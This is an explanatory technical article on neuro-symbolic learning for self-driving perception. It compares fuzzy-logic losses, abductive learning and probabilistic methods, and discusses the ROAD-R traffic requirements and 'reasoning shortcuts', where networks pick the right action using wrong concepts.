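Fuzzy logic treats 0.9 and 0.2 as degrees of truth and replaces each connective with arithmetic. "Not A" becomes 1 − A. For "or", Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, compare three common choices, which give three different answers here:

| Operator | a ∨ b | pedestrian ∨ red | Change if *red* rises by 0.01 | Change if *pedestrian* rises by 0.01 |
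|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the larger of a and b | 0.9 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | a + b − ab | 0.92 | +0.008 | +0.001 |

The last two columns matter more than the values because training changes the network in proportion to them. For an image labelled *stop*, the Gödel operator trains only the concept with the highest score. The Łukasiewicz operator trains neither concept, because its value for the rule is already at the maximum. The product operator raises both concepts, but its effect on *red* is eight times as strong as on *pedestrian*. The exact sum has the same ratio, so the probabilistic methods also favour whichever concept already scores higher, even if it is wrong.

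The product operator agrees with the exact probability here only because each concept occurs once. An engineer could also write the condition for stopping as pedestrian ∨ (¬pedestrian ∧ red), which has the same truth table. The probability is still 0.92, but the product operator now gives 0.776. With fuzzy logic, two equivalent versions of a traffic rule can therefore train a network differently.

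A fuzzy formula can also be fully satisfied when no concept is true. If a pedestrian, a cyclist and a red light each have a score of 0.4, the Łukasiewicz OR adds the scores to get 1.2 and caps the total at 1, so an image labelled *stop* produces no error. But each score rounds to false, and with all three concepts false, the rule allows the car to go.

Logic Tensor Networks are the best-known predictors of this kind. By default they use the product operator, and they minimise 1 minus the degree of truth. For the crossing image, this loss is 0.08 if the label is *stop*. To predict an action, they first find the most probable setting of the concepts, which for independent concepts means rounding each to true or false. They then select the action that makes K as true as possible. For the crossing image, *red* rounds to true and *pedestrian* to false, so the action is *stop*.

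### Working back from the action

Abductive learning starts from the labelled action and works out which concepts could explain it. For each training image, it takes these steps:

1. The concept extractor predicts the concepts, and the program rounds them to true or false.
2. A search finds the closest concept setting that fits the action label under K.
3. The extractor trains on that setting as if a person had annotated it.

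These automatic annotations are called pseudo-labels. For the crossing image labelled *stop*, the rounded concepts (a red light and no pedestrian) already fit the label, so training pushes *red* towards 1 and *pedestrian* towards 0. The label doesn't justify lowering *pedestrian*, since the car would also have to stop if someone were crossing at the red light. The exact sum would have raised *pedestrian* slightly. If the label were *go*, only the combination of no pedestrian and no red light would fit, so *red* would be pseudo-labelled as false.

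Sometimes several settings are equally close. If both concepts score 0.3 and the label is *stop*, the program can change either one to true, and its definition of "closest" then determines what the network learns.

Abductive learning doesn't require a differentiable formula, so an engineer can use ordinary code or an existing solver for the search. But according to Marconato and colleagues, training gets stuck in a poor solution more easily, as it also does with Logic Tensor Networks.

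### When the method changes the action

All these methods give the same action when the concept extractor is certain, but they can disagree when it is not. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a red light, and as it approaches a dim crossing, the extractor gives each a probability of 0.3.

If three hazard concepts are independent and each has probability 0.3, the probability of at least one hazard is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so a predictor that adds up the probabilities of the possible scenes outputs "stop". Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning round each concept first, which makes all three false and permits the car to go.

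Some probabilistic predictors also give *go* here. In Bortolotti and colleagues' work, the semantic probabilistic layers output the most probable complete assignment. The scene with no hazard has a probability of 0.343, while each scene with exactly one hazard has only 0.147. The most probable assignment is therefore an empty crossing, unless the network's direct prediction favours *stop*. The result depends on whether the program adds up the probabilities of all the scenes that require a stop before it chooses, which an engineer can easily overlook.

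Adding up the scores seems the better choice for a car, because several weak warnings then count for more than one. But the figure of 0.657 relies on the hazards being independent. If the three scores rise and fall together because of the same smudge on the lens, the true probability of a hazard could be as low as 0.3. If the hazards never occur together, it is 0.9. The Gödel operator returns the lower limit here, and the Łukasiewicz operator returns the upper one.

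Small errors add up as well. BDD-OIA has six reasons to stop, and if an extractor gives each a probability of 0.11 on an empty road, their combined probability is just over 0.5 and the car brakes unnecessarily. A developer can choose a threshold other than 0.5 to balance needless stops against missed hazards, but has to test it on real scenes.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | Uses K at test time? | Guarantee about its own output | Main cost |
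|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | yes | no action that contradicts K | exact sum for every image |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | yes | concepts and actions satisfy K together | exact sum for every image |
| Semantic loss | no | none | exact sum during training |
| Logic Tensor Networks | yes | none if the rounded concepts contradict K | arithmetic on the formula |
| Abductive learning | yes | no action that contradicts K | a search for every training image |

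The guarantee of Logic Tensor Networks can fail when K contains facts about concepts, such as red ⇒ ¬green. If the network assigns 0.9 to a red light and 0.6 to a green one, both round to true, so no action can satisfy K. The predictor then picks the action with the highest remaining degree of truth.

Correction layers close this gap by adjusting the network's scores before output. For the rule red ⇒ stop, a layer can replace the score for *stop* with the larger of the scores for *stop* and *red*. If the network returns 0.4 for *stop* and 0.9 for *red*, the corrected score for *stop* is 0.9. If both variables use the same threshold, *stop* is then true whenever *red* is. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) presents a general framework that makes any neural network comply with a given set of requirements by design.

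### Why exact sums are expensive

The probabilistic methods rely on a sum called a weighted model count. It adds up the weights of all assignments that satisfy the formula, where an assignment's weight is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The crossing rule needs only three terms for *stop*, but BDD-OIA's 21 concepts have 2,097,152 possible settings, and a program that listed them all would have to do so for every image, thousands of times during training.

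Weighted model counting is harder than checking whether a formula can be true, because it has to account for every satisfying assignment instead of finding just one. It is #P-complete, and no known method solves every case efficiently.

Many formulas have a structure that makes counting easier, and knowledge compilation exploits it. A compiler rewrites the formula once, before training, as a circuit of additions and multiplications. For pedestrian ∨ red, it can use the version that caused trouble for fuzzy logic: either there is a pedestrian, or there is no pedestrian and the light is red. These alternatives can't both be true, so their probabilities can be added:

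0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92

With the same trick, the calculation for BDD-OIA's six reasons to stop takes five additions and five multiplications instead of going through 63 combinations, not counting the subtraction of some probabilities from 1. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) explains that a program evaluates such a circuit from the bottom up to get the count, and works from the top down to find how to adjust the network.

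Compilation works well for the BDD-OIA formula, which splits into three separate parts. But some formulas still produce enormous circuits, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to drop some of the DCP-Bench-Open puzzles.

One response is to stop compiling early and use a partial circuit, which gives a lower bound on the count. But training on this bound can push the network's probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose the compiler has found only one of the scenes that require a stop, a red light without a pedestrian. The partial count is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Raising the probability of a pedestrian lowers this number, although it raises the true count, so training on an image labelled *stop* would lower the network's pedestrian probability.

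LUBAC, the method AIhub describes, also tracks the assignments that violate the formula. In the example, the only such assignment is a crossing with neither hazard, which has probability 0.08, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Using both bounds limits the error in the direction of training and adds almost no computation. The developers tested LUBAC on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, a standard type of probability model, not on driving. Training was more stable than with either bound alone, though a single bound sometimes generalised better. The bounds can also be loose if compilation stops too soon.

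Another approach trains neural networks to estimate the result in polynomial time, so computation time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the formula. *PiShield* (2024), which presents a software framework for adding requirements to neural networks, describes this as a way to address DeepProbLog's scaling problem while still guaranteeing compliance.

### ROAD-R: 243 requirements for street scenes

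The largest test of these ideas on driving video began with ROAD, a dataset of 22 videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box labels from a list of 41. Ten labels name the agent, such as *car* or *cyclist*, 19 describe what it is doing, and 12 give its location. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added 243 logical requirements, which they chose in three steps:

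1. They wrote an initial set by hand.
2. They removed requirements that followed from others.
3. They kept only those that every annotated box satisfied.

Of the 243 requirements, 214 are very short and prevent two labels from both being true, such as ¬red ∨ ¬green. The longer ones limit what each agent can do or where it can be. One requires anything crossing the road to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the 243 requirements allow 4,985,868 combinations of the 41 labels, about one in 441,000 of those possible.

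These requirements are mainly facts about the world and the labels, such as "a traffic light cannot turn left", rather than traffic law. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people break them, and a correct description of the scene would then violate the formula. The 41 labels also don't include the actions of the car carrying the camera, so the requirements can't cover what that car must do at a red light. Satisfying all 243 requirements makes a detector's description of the street consistent, which is useful, but it doesn't amount to obeying a traffic rule.

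The third step forced Giunchiglia and colleagues to drop the requirement that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some annotations violated it. The step also let through the false requirement that a cyclist cannot brake, because no cyclist in the dataset has the label *brake*, whose definition mentions brake lights. Another requirement even lists cyclists among the road users that can brake. If these requirements are hard constraints, a detector can never report a braking cyclist, even when one is clearly visible.

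### How often detectors broke the requirements

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video detectors without the requirements. More than 90% of the detectors' predictions violated at least one requirement, at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 for counting a label as predicted. All six detectors sometimes reported that a traffic light was red and green at once.

The detectors probably contradicted themselves less often than the 90% figure suggests. A box with no labels violates exactly two requirements, namely that every box has an agent and that every agent except a traffic light has a location. Most predictions violated about two requirements, and the share with violations rose to 99% at the highest threshold, where fewer labels count. This suggests that many violations were missing labels.

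*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) reports that DETR, a widely used object detector, satisfied all the requirements in only 27.5% of frames. This rate isn't directly comparable to the earlier one because the test used a different kind of detector and counted whole frames. But in both tests, training on labels that always satisfied the rules wasn't enough to teach the detectors to follow them.

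### What enforcing them changed

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried the requirements both as a soft constraint, using fuzzy logic, and as a hard one. For the hard constraint, they passed each prediction to a solver that changed labels until all the requirements held. Finding the smallest correction is NP-complete and could take very long in the worst case, but here the solver took at most about a thousandth of a second.

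Their measure of accuracy is the frame mean average precision, which reflects how well a detector finds and labels boxes, averaged over the labels. A predicted box has to overlap the true one by at least half. The results for RCGRU, the detector with the highest score before any changes, show what each option did:

| Version of RCGRU | Accuracy (%) | Always satisfies the requirements? |
|---|---|---|
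| Unmodified | 30.78 | no |
| Product loss | 30.67 | no |
| Gödel loss | 29.57 | no |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 31.78 | no |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | yes |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | yes |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted correction | 31.81 | yes |

The fuzzy losses didn't significantly reduce the number of predictions with violations, even when they improved accuracy. A developer who adds a fuzzy loss and sees better accuracy therefore can't assume that the model violates the constraints less often.

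Correcting as few labels as possible made all six detectors slightly less accurate. Suppose a detector gives the same traffic light 0.95 for red and 0.55 for green. Removing either label is a single change, so a solver that only counts changes may remove the wrong one. The weighted correction instead sets a penalty for changing each label, equal to the detector's confidence in that label multiplied by its past accuracy on it. If the detector is equally accurate on both colours, the solver then removes green. The weighted correction never lowered any detector's accuracy.

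For each of the six detectors, the best combination of loss and correction gained between 0.19 and 1.38 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of nine methods, and each method's scores come from its best settings. A more reliable finding is that the detectors lost almost no accuracy when made to comply fully. The DETR experiment supports this. A system called NeuPSL, which searches for valid labels close to the detector's own, raised the share of frames without violations from 27.5% to 100%, while F1 went from 0.457 to 0.461 in a single run.

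A network can also comply fully with the formula and still predict poorly. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, a semantic probabilistic layer with the correct ROAD-R formula had an F1 of only 0.31, even though the layer rules out every violation by construction.

### More labels or more logic

Stoian and colleagues continued the work on fuzzy losses with ROAD-R, and their first obstacle was memory. A detector processes tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, and the standard method stores a number for every combination of box, requirement and label. They estimated that this would take more than 100 GiB of graphics memory for a problem of similar size. Since most requirements involve only two labels, nearly all of those numbers are zero, and skipping them reduced memory use to below 25 GiB. On the same hardware, the standard method could handle at most 40 of the 243 requirements.

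They then trained RCGRU with different shares of the labelled data. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Labelled data | No formula | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The formula helped most when labels were scarce. With 20% of the labels, the detector trained with the Gödel loss came within a point of the plain detector trained with 50%. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz loss helped. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the plain detector did slightly better with 75% of the labels than with all of them.

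Although the network learned nothing from the Łukasiewicz loss in the crossing example, the loss may have succeeded because of how it treats requirements like ¬red ∨ ¬green. It is zero until the two scores add up to more than 1, so it affects the network only when its predictions are close to a real contradiction. Stoian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Since a fuzzy loss needs no annotations, training can also use unlabelled video. Stoian and colleagues trained a detector on 10% labelled and 10% unlabelled data, adding the loss only after an initial period of ordinary training. With the product loss, the detector scored 27.24, compared with 24.49 for the plain detector trained on the labelled data alone. When they used the product loss from the start, it scored 25.79.

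*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) extends the approach to 198,000 frames from American cities, with 251 requirements adapted from ROAD-R. Its developers used the requirements to check the annotations before training any model. They sent every violation back to the annotators and repeated the check four times until none remained. This led to corrections in 6,276 of the tracks that follow a road user through a video, and let them include the rule about moving towards and away from the car, which ROAD-R had to drop.

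The effect on training was smaller. On the test set, the Gödel loss raised accuracy for locations from 15.72% to 16.89% and for agents from 19.61% to 19.96%, but lowered it for actions from 16.00% to 15.66%. Training took about 2.75 times as long. A team with a limited budget may benefit most from using such a formula to check the annotations, because this finds errors that would otherwise affect every later model and test.

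### Harder rules than ROAD-R's

ROAD-R's requirements are easier to satisfy than a full set of traffic rules. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) call ROAD-R's requirements "very simple" and present a generator of artificial tasks with harder constraints. In their tests, correcting predictions with an exact solver worked better than correction layers that use a differentiable shortcut. This supports using a solver when a few milliseconds per prediction are acceptable, though its running time can grow sharply as the formula gets harder.

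Buleshnyi and colleagues' most awkward result for neuro-symbolic methods is that a sequential network trained without the constraints had the best accuracy on true-or-false tasks and almost never violated the constraints, because it had learned them from the examples. DeepProbLog did better than an ordinary network when the network was small and the constraints were informative but not trivial to satisfy. However, they made sure that every example for learning with constraints satisfied the formula. Recorded traffic is not guaranteed to do so, and a hard constraint is most useful where the data and the law disagree.

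## How a network can obey the rules with the wrong concepts

A network can choose the right action for every image, satisfy the rule every time, and still be wrong about what is on the road. Under the crossing rule, K = (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop, suppose a network sets *red* to true whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never sets *pedestrian* to true. The car then stops exactly when it should. But whenever someone crosses without a red light, the network reports a red light that isn't there, and checking its actions against the labels can't reveal the error.

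### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

The definition compares two descriptions of the same scene. Let g be the true list of concepts and c the list that the network predicts. The concept mapping α links each true description to a predicted one, so c = α(g). In the example, α turns "pedestrian, no red light" into "red light, no pedestrian". If β(c) is the action that K assigns to a description c, the mapping is error-free when

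β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true description g in the training data

The intended mapping leaves g unchanged, so α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other error-free mapping. Marconato and colleagues give essentially this definition in their 2026 survey. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues had defined a shortcut as a property of the concept extractor, whose concept probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible but differ from the true ones.

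Both versions exclude a network that only needs more training. If a network misses pedestrians and the car drives on, its actions are wrong too, and more data may fix the problem. A network with a shortcut already has the best possible training score, so more training on the same labels does not push it toward the right concepts. The 2026 version also covers mappings that are correct on every training scene but wrong on scenes missing from the training data.

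### Counting the error-free mappings

The 2023 paper includes a theorem for counting these mappings. Its simplest form relies on five assumptions:

- The image settles which concepts are true, so no pedestrian is hidden behind a van.
- The concepts settle the action, and every label follows the formula.
- The network gives a definite description, and gives the same one to all images of the same kind of scene.
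- The network is flexible enough to learn any mapping.
- Every possible description occurs in the training data.

Under these assumptions, the network works like a lookup table with one row for each true description. A row can contain any description that leads to the same action as the true one. If n descriptions lead to an action, there are n such rows with n choices each, which makes nⁿ combinations. The total is the product over all actions:

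number of error-free mappings = n₁^n₁ × n₂^n₂ × …

At the crossing, one description (no pedestrian and no red light) leads to *go*, and the other three lead to *stop*. So 3³ × 1¹ = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings are error-free. One of the 27 is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The count in the 2023 theorem includes the intended mapping, while the 2026 version subtracts it.

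The count is the same for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss, because all three match ordinary logic when the concepts are certain. It leaves out networks whose concept predictions are uncertain. For an image with a red light, a DeepProbLog network can assign probability 1 to *red* and any probability to *pedestrian*, and the probability of *stop* is still 1. Counting these cases would make the number of shortcuts infinite.

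A count of zero is more reassuring. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that if no shortcut exists among the definite mappings, none exists among the uncertain ones either. The proof requires that splitting probability between descriptions with different actions never makes the inference layer's most likely action more likely, a condition DeepProbLog meets. With no shortcuts of either kind, perfect training on action labels would be enough to teach the right concepts.

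### What makes shortcuts possible

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the formula, the training data, the architecture of the concept extractor and the training objective. The crossing example shows the effect of each.

| Conditions | Error-free mappings |
|---|---|
| All four kinds of scene in training, any mapping possible | 27 |
| Pedestrians appear only with red lights, any mapping possible | 36 |
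| All four kinds of scene, each concept read separately | 1 |
| Pedestrians appear only with red lights, each concept read separately | 2 |
| All four kinds of scene, different scenes must get different descriptions | 6 |

The formula creates the ambiguity by giving three of the four descriptions the same action. If each description had its own action, only the intended mapping would be error-free.

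Gaps in the training data make the problem worse. If pedestrians appear in training only with red lights, no label constrains how the network describes a pedestrian at a crossing with no red light. The network can use any of the four descriptions, including an empty road, so the count rises to 3 × 3 × 4 × 1 = 36.

The architecture determines which mappings the network can learn. Suppose *pedestrian* can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and *red* only on whether there is a red light. An empty crossing must produce *go*, so both concepts must be false when their objects are absent. A pedestrian alone must produce *stop*, and since *red* is false there, *pedestrian* must be true. The same argument applies to a red light alone, so only the intended mapping remains.

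This argument fails if pedestrians appear in the training data only with red lights. The red light is then enough to produce every *stop*, so *pedestrian* never has to be true. A second mapping, which detects every red light but no pedestrians, therefore also fits the training data perfectly. A car that uses this mapping will not stop for a pedestrian who crosses when there is no red light.

A network that reads each concept separately must also tie each name to the right object. The counting program that Bortolotti and colleagues supply with rsbench allows a predicted concept to depend on any single true concept. The crossing rule then has two error-free mappings, because *pedestrian* and *red* can be swapped. For a rule with three conditions that must all hold, the program finds six such mappings, one for each way of assigning the names. If the training data contain only one example, the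 number rises to 48 or 336, depending on that example's label.

Marconato and colleagues used two small tasks with complete data to test the effect of the architecture. One was to decide whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks repeatedly until each had 30 runs with a nearly perfect fit. Every run on the bits learned a shortcut, as did between 83% and 100% of the runs on the digits, depending on the method. No run learned a shortcut when the networks processed each bit or digit separately.

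Separate reading is easy with digits because each has its own image, whereas a street scene has pedestrians, lights and cars in the same picture. Even with digits, separate reading did not help when the data had gaps. In another test, the networks learned sums from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each either all even or all odd. A network can then read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get every training sum of even digits right. The semantic loss model reached a label F1 of 99.3% with a concept F1 of 0.2%.

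The last cause is that the training objective rewards only the right action. Adding a term that rewards the network for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image would discourage it from describing different scenes the same way. At the crossing, this would still leave 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 error-free mappings, five of them shortcuts.

### What the count for BDD-OIA shows

The number of mappings grows extremely fast with the number of concepts. The six-concept stop rule sends 61 descriptions to *stop* and three to *go*, which gives 61⁶¹ × 3³ mappings, or about 10¹¹⁰. For the full set of 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues calculate

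1¹ × 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)² ≈ 10⁹⁰³

The first three factors use the paper's numbers of concept settings for neither action, for *forward*, and for *stop*. The bracket uses the corresponding numbers for one turning direction, and squaring it covers both left and right.

The exponent depends heavily on the rules and on how the network is assumed to process concepts. With the repaired rules, which map 188 descriptions to *stop* and four to *forward*, the same calculation gives about 10⁶⁴². The published calculation also assumes that the network processes the three groups of concepts separately. If the concepts for a left turn could also depend on the main traffic light, as they can in an ordinary network, the count would have about 6.7 million digits.

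BDD-OIA doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions either. Its 16,082 training images can cover at most about 2% of the 786,432 concept settings that ABLkit's code accepts, and the missing settings would make the theorem's count larger. Also, no concept setting can produce the right answer for the images labelled both *forward* and *stop*.

A count of either 10⁶⁴² or 10⁹⁰³ shows that the action labels and the formula fall far short of determining the concepts. Neither count shows how likely a network is to learn a shortcut, because both give every mapping equal weight. Nearly all of these mappings are arbitrary tables. One might label a red light as a cyclist, a red light with a stop sign as a parked car, and a red light with a pedestrian correctly. Training is unlikely to produce such a table, since similar images tend to get similar predictions. Two mappings that differ in a single rare scene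 also count as separate shortcuts, even if the difference would never matter.

Having few shortcuts doesn't make a rule safe either. If the network reads each concept separately and pedestrians appear only at red lights, the crossing rule has just one shortcut, in which the network never detects pedestrians. Experiments have to determine how often networks learn shortcuts, and which ones.

### The 2023 experiment on BDD-OIA

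Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with the 21 concepts and the rule formula. They chose it because it was the only one of their three methods that guarantees compliance. They compared several versions:

- one trained on action labels alone
- one with an entropy term, which rewards the network for varying its concept predictions
- one with concept supervision
- one with both additions
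- one whose concept extractor they trained only on concept annotations and then froze, so that the formula played no part in training

They also ran Sawada and Nakamura's network, which learns the named concepts together with some unnamed ones and derives the actions from all of them without a formula. The table gives the mean F1 in percent on the test set, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

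| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| With concept supervision | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| With both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Trained on concepts only, formula added afterwards | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's network | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

Concept supervision raised the concept F1 by 21 points and lowered the label F1 by three. Marconato and colleagues conclude that without it, DeepProbLog predicts the right actions using poor concepts. When they compared true and predicted descriptions on the training set, they found that for certain actions, the version without concept supervision gave every scene the same description.

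The standard deviations support the paper's conclusion. Across ten runs with action labels only, the label F1 hardly changed, while the concept F1 varied by about six points. This is what we would expect if the action labels do not determine which concepts the network learns.

### How much of the low score shortcuts explain

Shortcuts account for only part of the gap between a concept F1 of 39.4 and 100. Even with annotations for every concept, the score was only about 60, so the missing supervision explains at most about 21 of the 61 points. The other 40 must have other causes, such as concepts that are hard to recognise in a single frame and annotations that often leave out things on the road.

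In thousands of frames, the annotated concepts rule out a left turn that the action label permits. Marconato and colleagues found that every version of DeepProbLog predicted the turning concepts as false, with or without supervision. This isn't a shortcut, because no network can match both the concept labels and the action label in those frames.

The version trained only on concepts had the lowest label F1 in the table, which suggests the same conflict. If the annotations were error-free and the formula correct, better concepts should not make the actions worse. Without concept supervision, the network can adjust its concepts to fit action labels that the annotated concepts would contradict.

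A label F1 of 71.4 is also far from perfect. By definition, a shortcut fits the training labels as well as possible. The theorem assumes that a perfect fit exists, but none does on BDD-OIA. The networks may have learned something close to a shortcut, but incomplete learning could produce the same test scores.

Even the concept F1 needs careful interpretation. In Sawada and Nakamura's paper, their network had a mean explanation F1 of 0.342, compared with 0.621 here. The later figure probably averages two F1 scores for each concept, one for detecting its presence and one for detecting its absence, which raises the score of a network that rarely reports rare concepts. A result from Bortolotti and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, fits this explanation. In one of their tests on SDD-OIA, a method that gave nearly the same description to every image got about 74% of concepts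 right and had a concept F1 of 0.42. At 74% accuracy, always giving the more common answer would produce a two-sided average of 0.425.

If the 2023 scores use the same average, a program that never reports any concept would score about 47% on BDD-OIA. DeepProbLog's 39.4% would be worse than that, and adding the entropy term would only raise it to about the same level. This would strengthen the case against training on action labels alone, but how the scores were calculated is a guess.

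The experiment is good evidence that a network doesn't learn these 21 concepts from action labels and a formula. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the data are too flawed to distinguish them from other errors. An experiment on synthetic scenes, where every concept label is known, avoids most of these problems.

### An ambulance at a red light

The best-known example of the danger, from the 2023 paper, reuses the learned concepts in an autonomous ambulance. The ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, so the rule becomes stop ⇔ pedestrian. If the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights, this rule permits the ambulance to drive at someone on the road.

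Not every shortcut has this result. The 27 error-free mappings for the crossing rule fall into three groups:

| Behaviour in an emergency | Mappings |
|---|---|
| Right action in all four kinds of scene | 4 |
| Stops needlessly at a red light, but never drives at a pedestrian | 8 |
| Drives at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene | 15 |

The four mappings in the top row are the intended one and three harmless shortcuts, which are wrong only about whether there is a red light as well as a pedestrian. All 27 perform equally well before the rule changes, so a developer who tests only a network's actions can't tell which group it belongs to.

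Bortolotti and colleagues turned this example into an experiment with SDD-OIA. They trained five kinds of model on 6,820 synthetic street scenes and tested them on 1,464 scenes under the ordinary rules and 1,000 under the emergency rules. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used the formula. The concept bottleneck model, which had concept annotations for about 700 examples, predicts concepts and derives the actions from them with a learned linear layer. The last two were an ordinary convolutional network and a small network on top of CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions.

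| Model | Label F1, ordinary rules | Concept F1 | Label F1, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model did worse under the emergency rules. DeepProbLog lost 18 points even though it had the correct new formula, so its concepts were evidently not good enough to reuse. It also used only about 14% of all the different descriptions, true or predicted, that occurred in the test. This suggests it had merged many kinds of scene into a few.

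The size of the drop doesn't follow the concept F1. The concept bottleneck model had the highest concept F1 and lost 15 points, while the network on CLIP had the lowest and lost nine. One reason is that the concept F1 averages over 21 concepts, while the emergency rules depend mainly on whether the network separates red lights from everything else that requires a stop. Another is that the last two models don't output concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues estimated them afterwards with a method they describe as not always reliable.

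The results for those two models are also hard to interpret because the models contain no formula that engineers could replace, and the paper doesn't explain how they would take an emergency into account. If they kept applying the old rules, the score of 0.81 for the network on CLIP would mean that the old rules still give mostly the right answers in the emergency test. DeepProbLog would then have done worse with the correct new rules than that network did with the old ones.

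The F1 scores also don't show how often a model would have driven at a pedestrian, because they combine that mistake with needless stops at red lights. The experiment shows that concepts learned from action labels transfer poorly to a new rule, but it doesn't measure the risk in the ambulance story.

### Are wrong concepts harmless if the actions are right?

Engineers who never plan to build an ambulance could argue that shortcuts don't concern them, because their car stops when it should. Marconato and colleagues partly agree, writing that shortcuts are not an issue where the only goal is accurate predictions that comply with the formula. On BDD-OIA, requiring better concepts even lowered label F1 by three points.

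The objection is sound if the rules never change and the training data cover every kind of scene the car will meet. The second condition is very hard to meet on a road, and testing may not reveal the missing scenes, because a test set drawn from the same recordings usually has the same gaps as the training set. If both contain pedestrians only at red lights, the network that never detects pedestrians gets a perfect score. Even under the same rules, it becomes dangerous when a person crosses where there is no light.

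Rules also change. A car that moves to a place where drivers may turn right on red needs a formula that treats red lights and pedestrians differently. Engineers add concepts over time as well. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and then has to learn about stop signs. Since a stop sign also requires a stop, further training may merge it with the red light.

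Wrong concepts undermine explanations and formal proofs even if the car's actions stay correct. For example, a proof that the car always satisfies *pedestrian* ⇒ *stop* doesn't show that it stops for pedestrians if the network never predicts *pedestrian*, because the formula then holds whatever the car does.

The objection is strongest for a system that uses its concepts only to choose the action. But if nobody needs to read or reuse the concepts, naming them adds little, and an ordinary network with a check on its output may work as well.

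### When the network learns the rules too

Some models learn the rule that maps concepts to actions instead of being given it as a formula. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts to these models. They define a joint reasoning shortcut as a combination of concepts and learned rule that predicts every training label correctly but differs from the intended combination. They don't count differences that the learned rule undoes. For example, a model might learn a concept that is true exactly when there is no red light, but this isn't a shortcut if its rule uses the concept with that meaning.

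Learning the rule along with the concepts makes the ambiguity much greater. At the crossing, a learned rule can assign *stop* or *go* to each of the four descriptions. If it assigns *stop* to s of them, s³ × (4 − s) concept mappings produce no errors. Across all possible rules, that gives 216 combinations of rule and mapping. Eight are the intended one or harmless renamings of it, which leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when K is fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with the rule given and about 100,000 joint ones in a task that asks whether the sum of two small handwritten digits is odd.

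Bortolotti and colleagues also found joint shortcuts in trained models. On the full version of the odd-sum task, models that learned the rule had label F1 scores of at least 0.90, but their concept F1 was never above 0.49. Given the true digits, the learned rules did about as well as guessing. On a task with images of simple 3D objects, two such models had a label F1 of 0.99, while their rules scored 0.01 on the true concepts.

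The rule a model learns can be wrong even if every concept is right. If pedestrians appear in training only with red lights, a model can recognise both perfectly and learn to stop if and only if the light is red. The model would pass a test of its concepts, but the car would fail to stop for a pedestrian who crosses when there is no red light.

Bortolotti and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the odd-sum task. They trained a concept bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on only those pairs.

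| Supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels and rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels and concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Labels, concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

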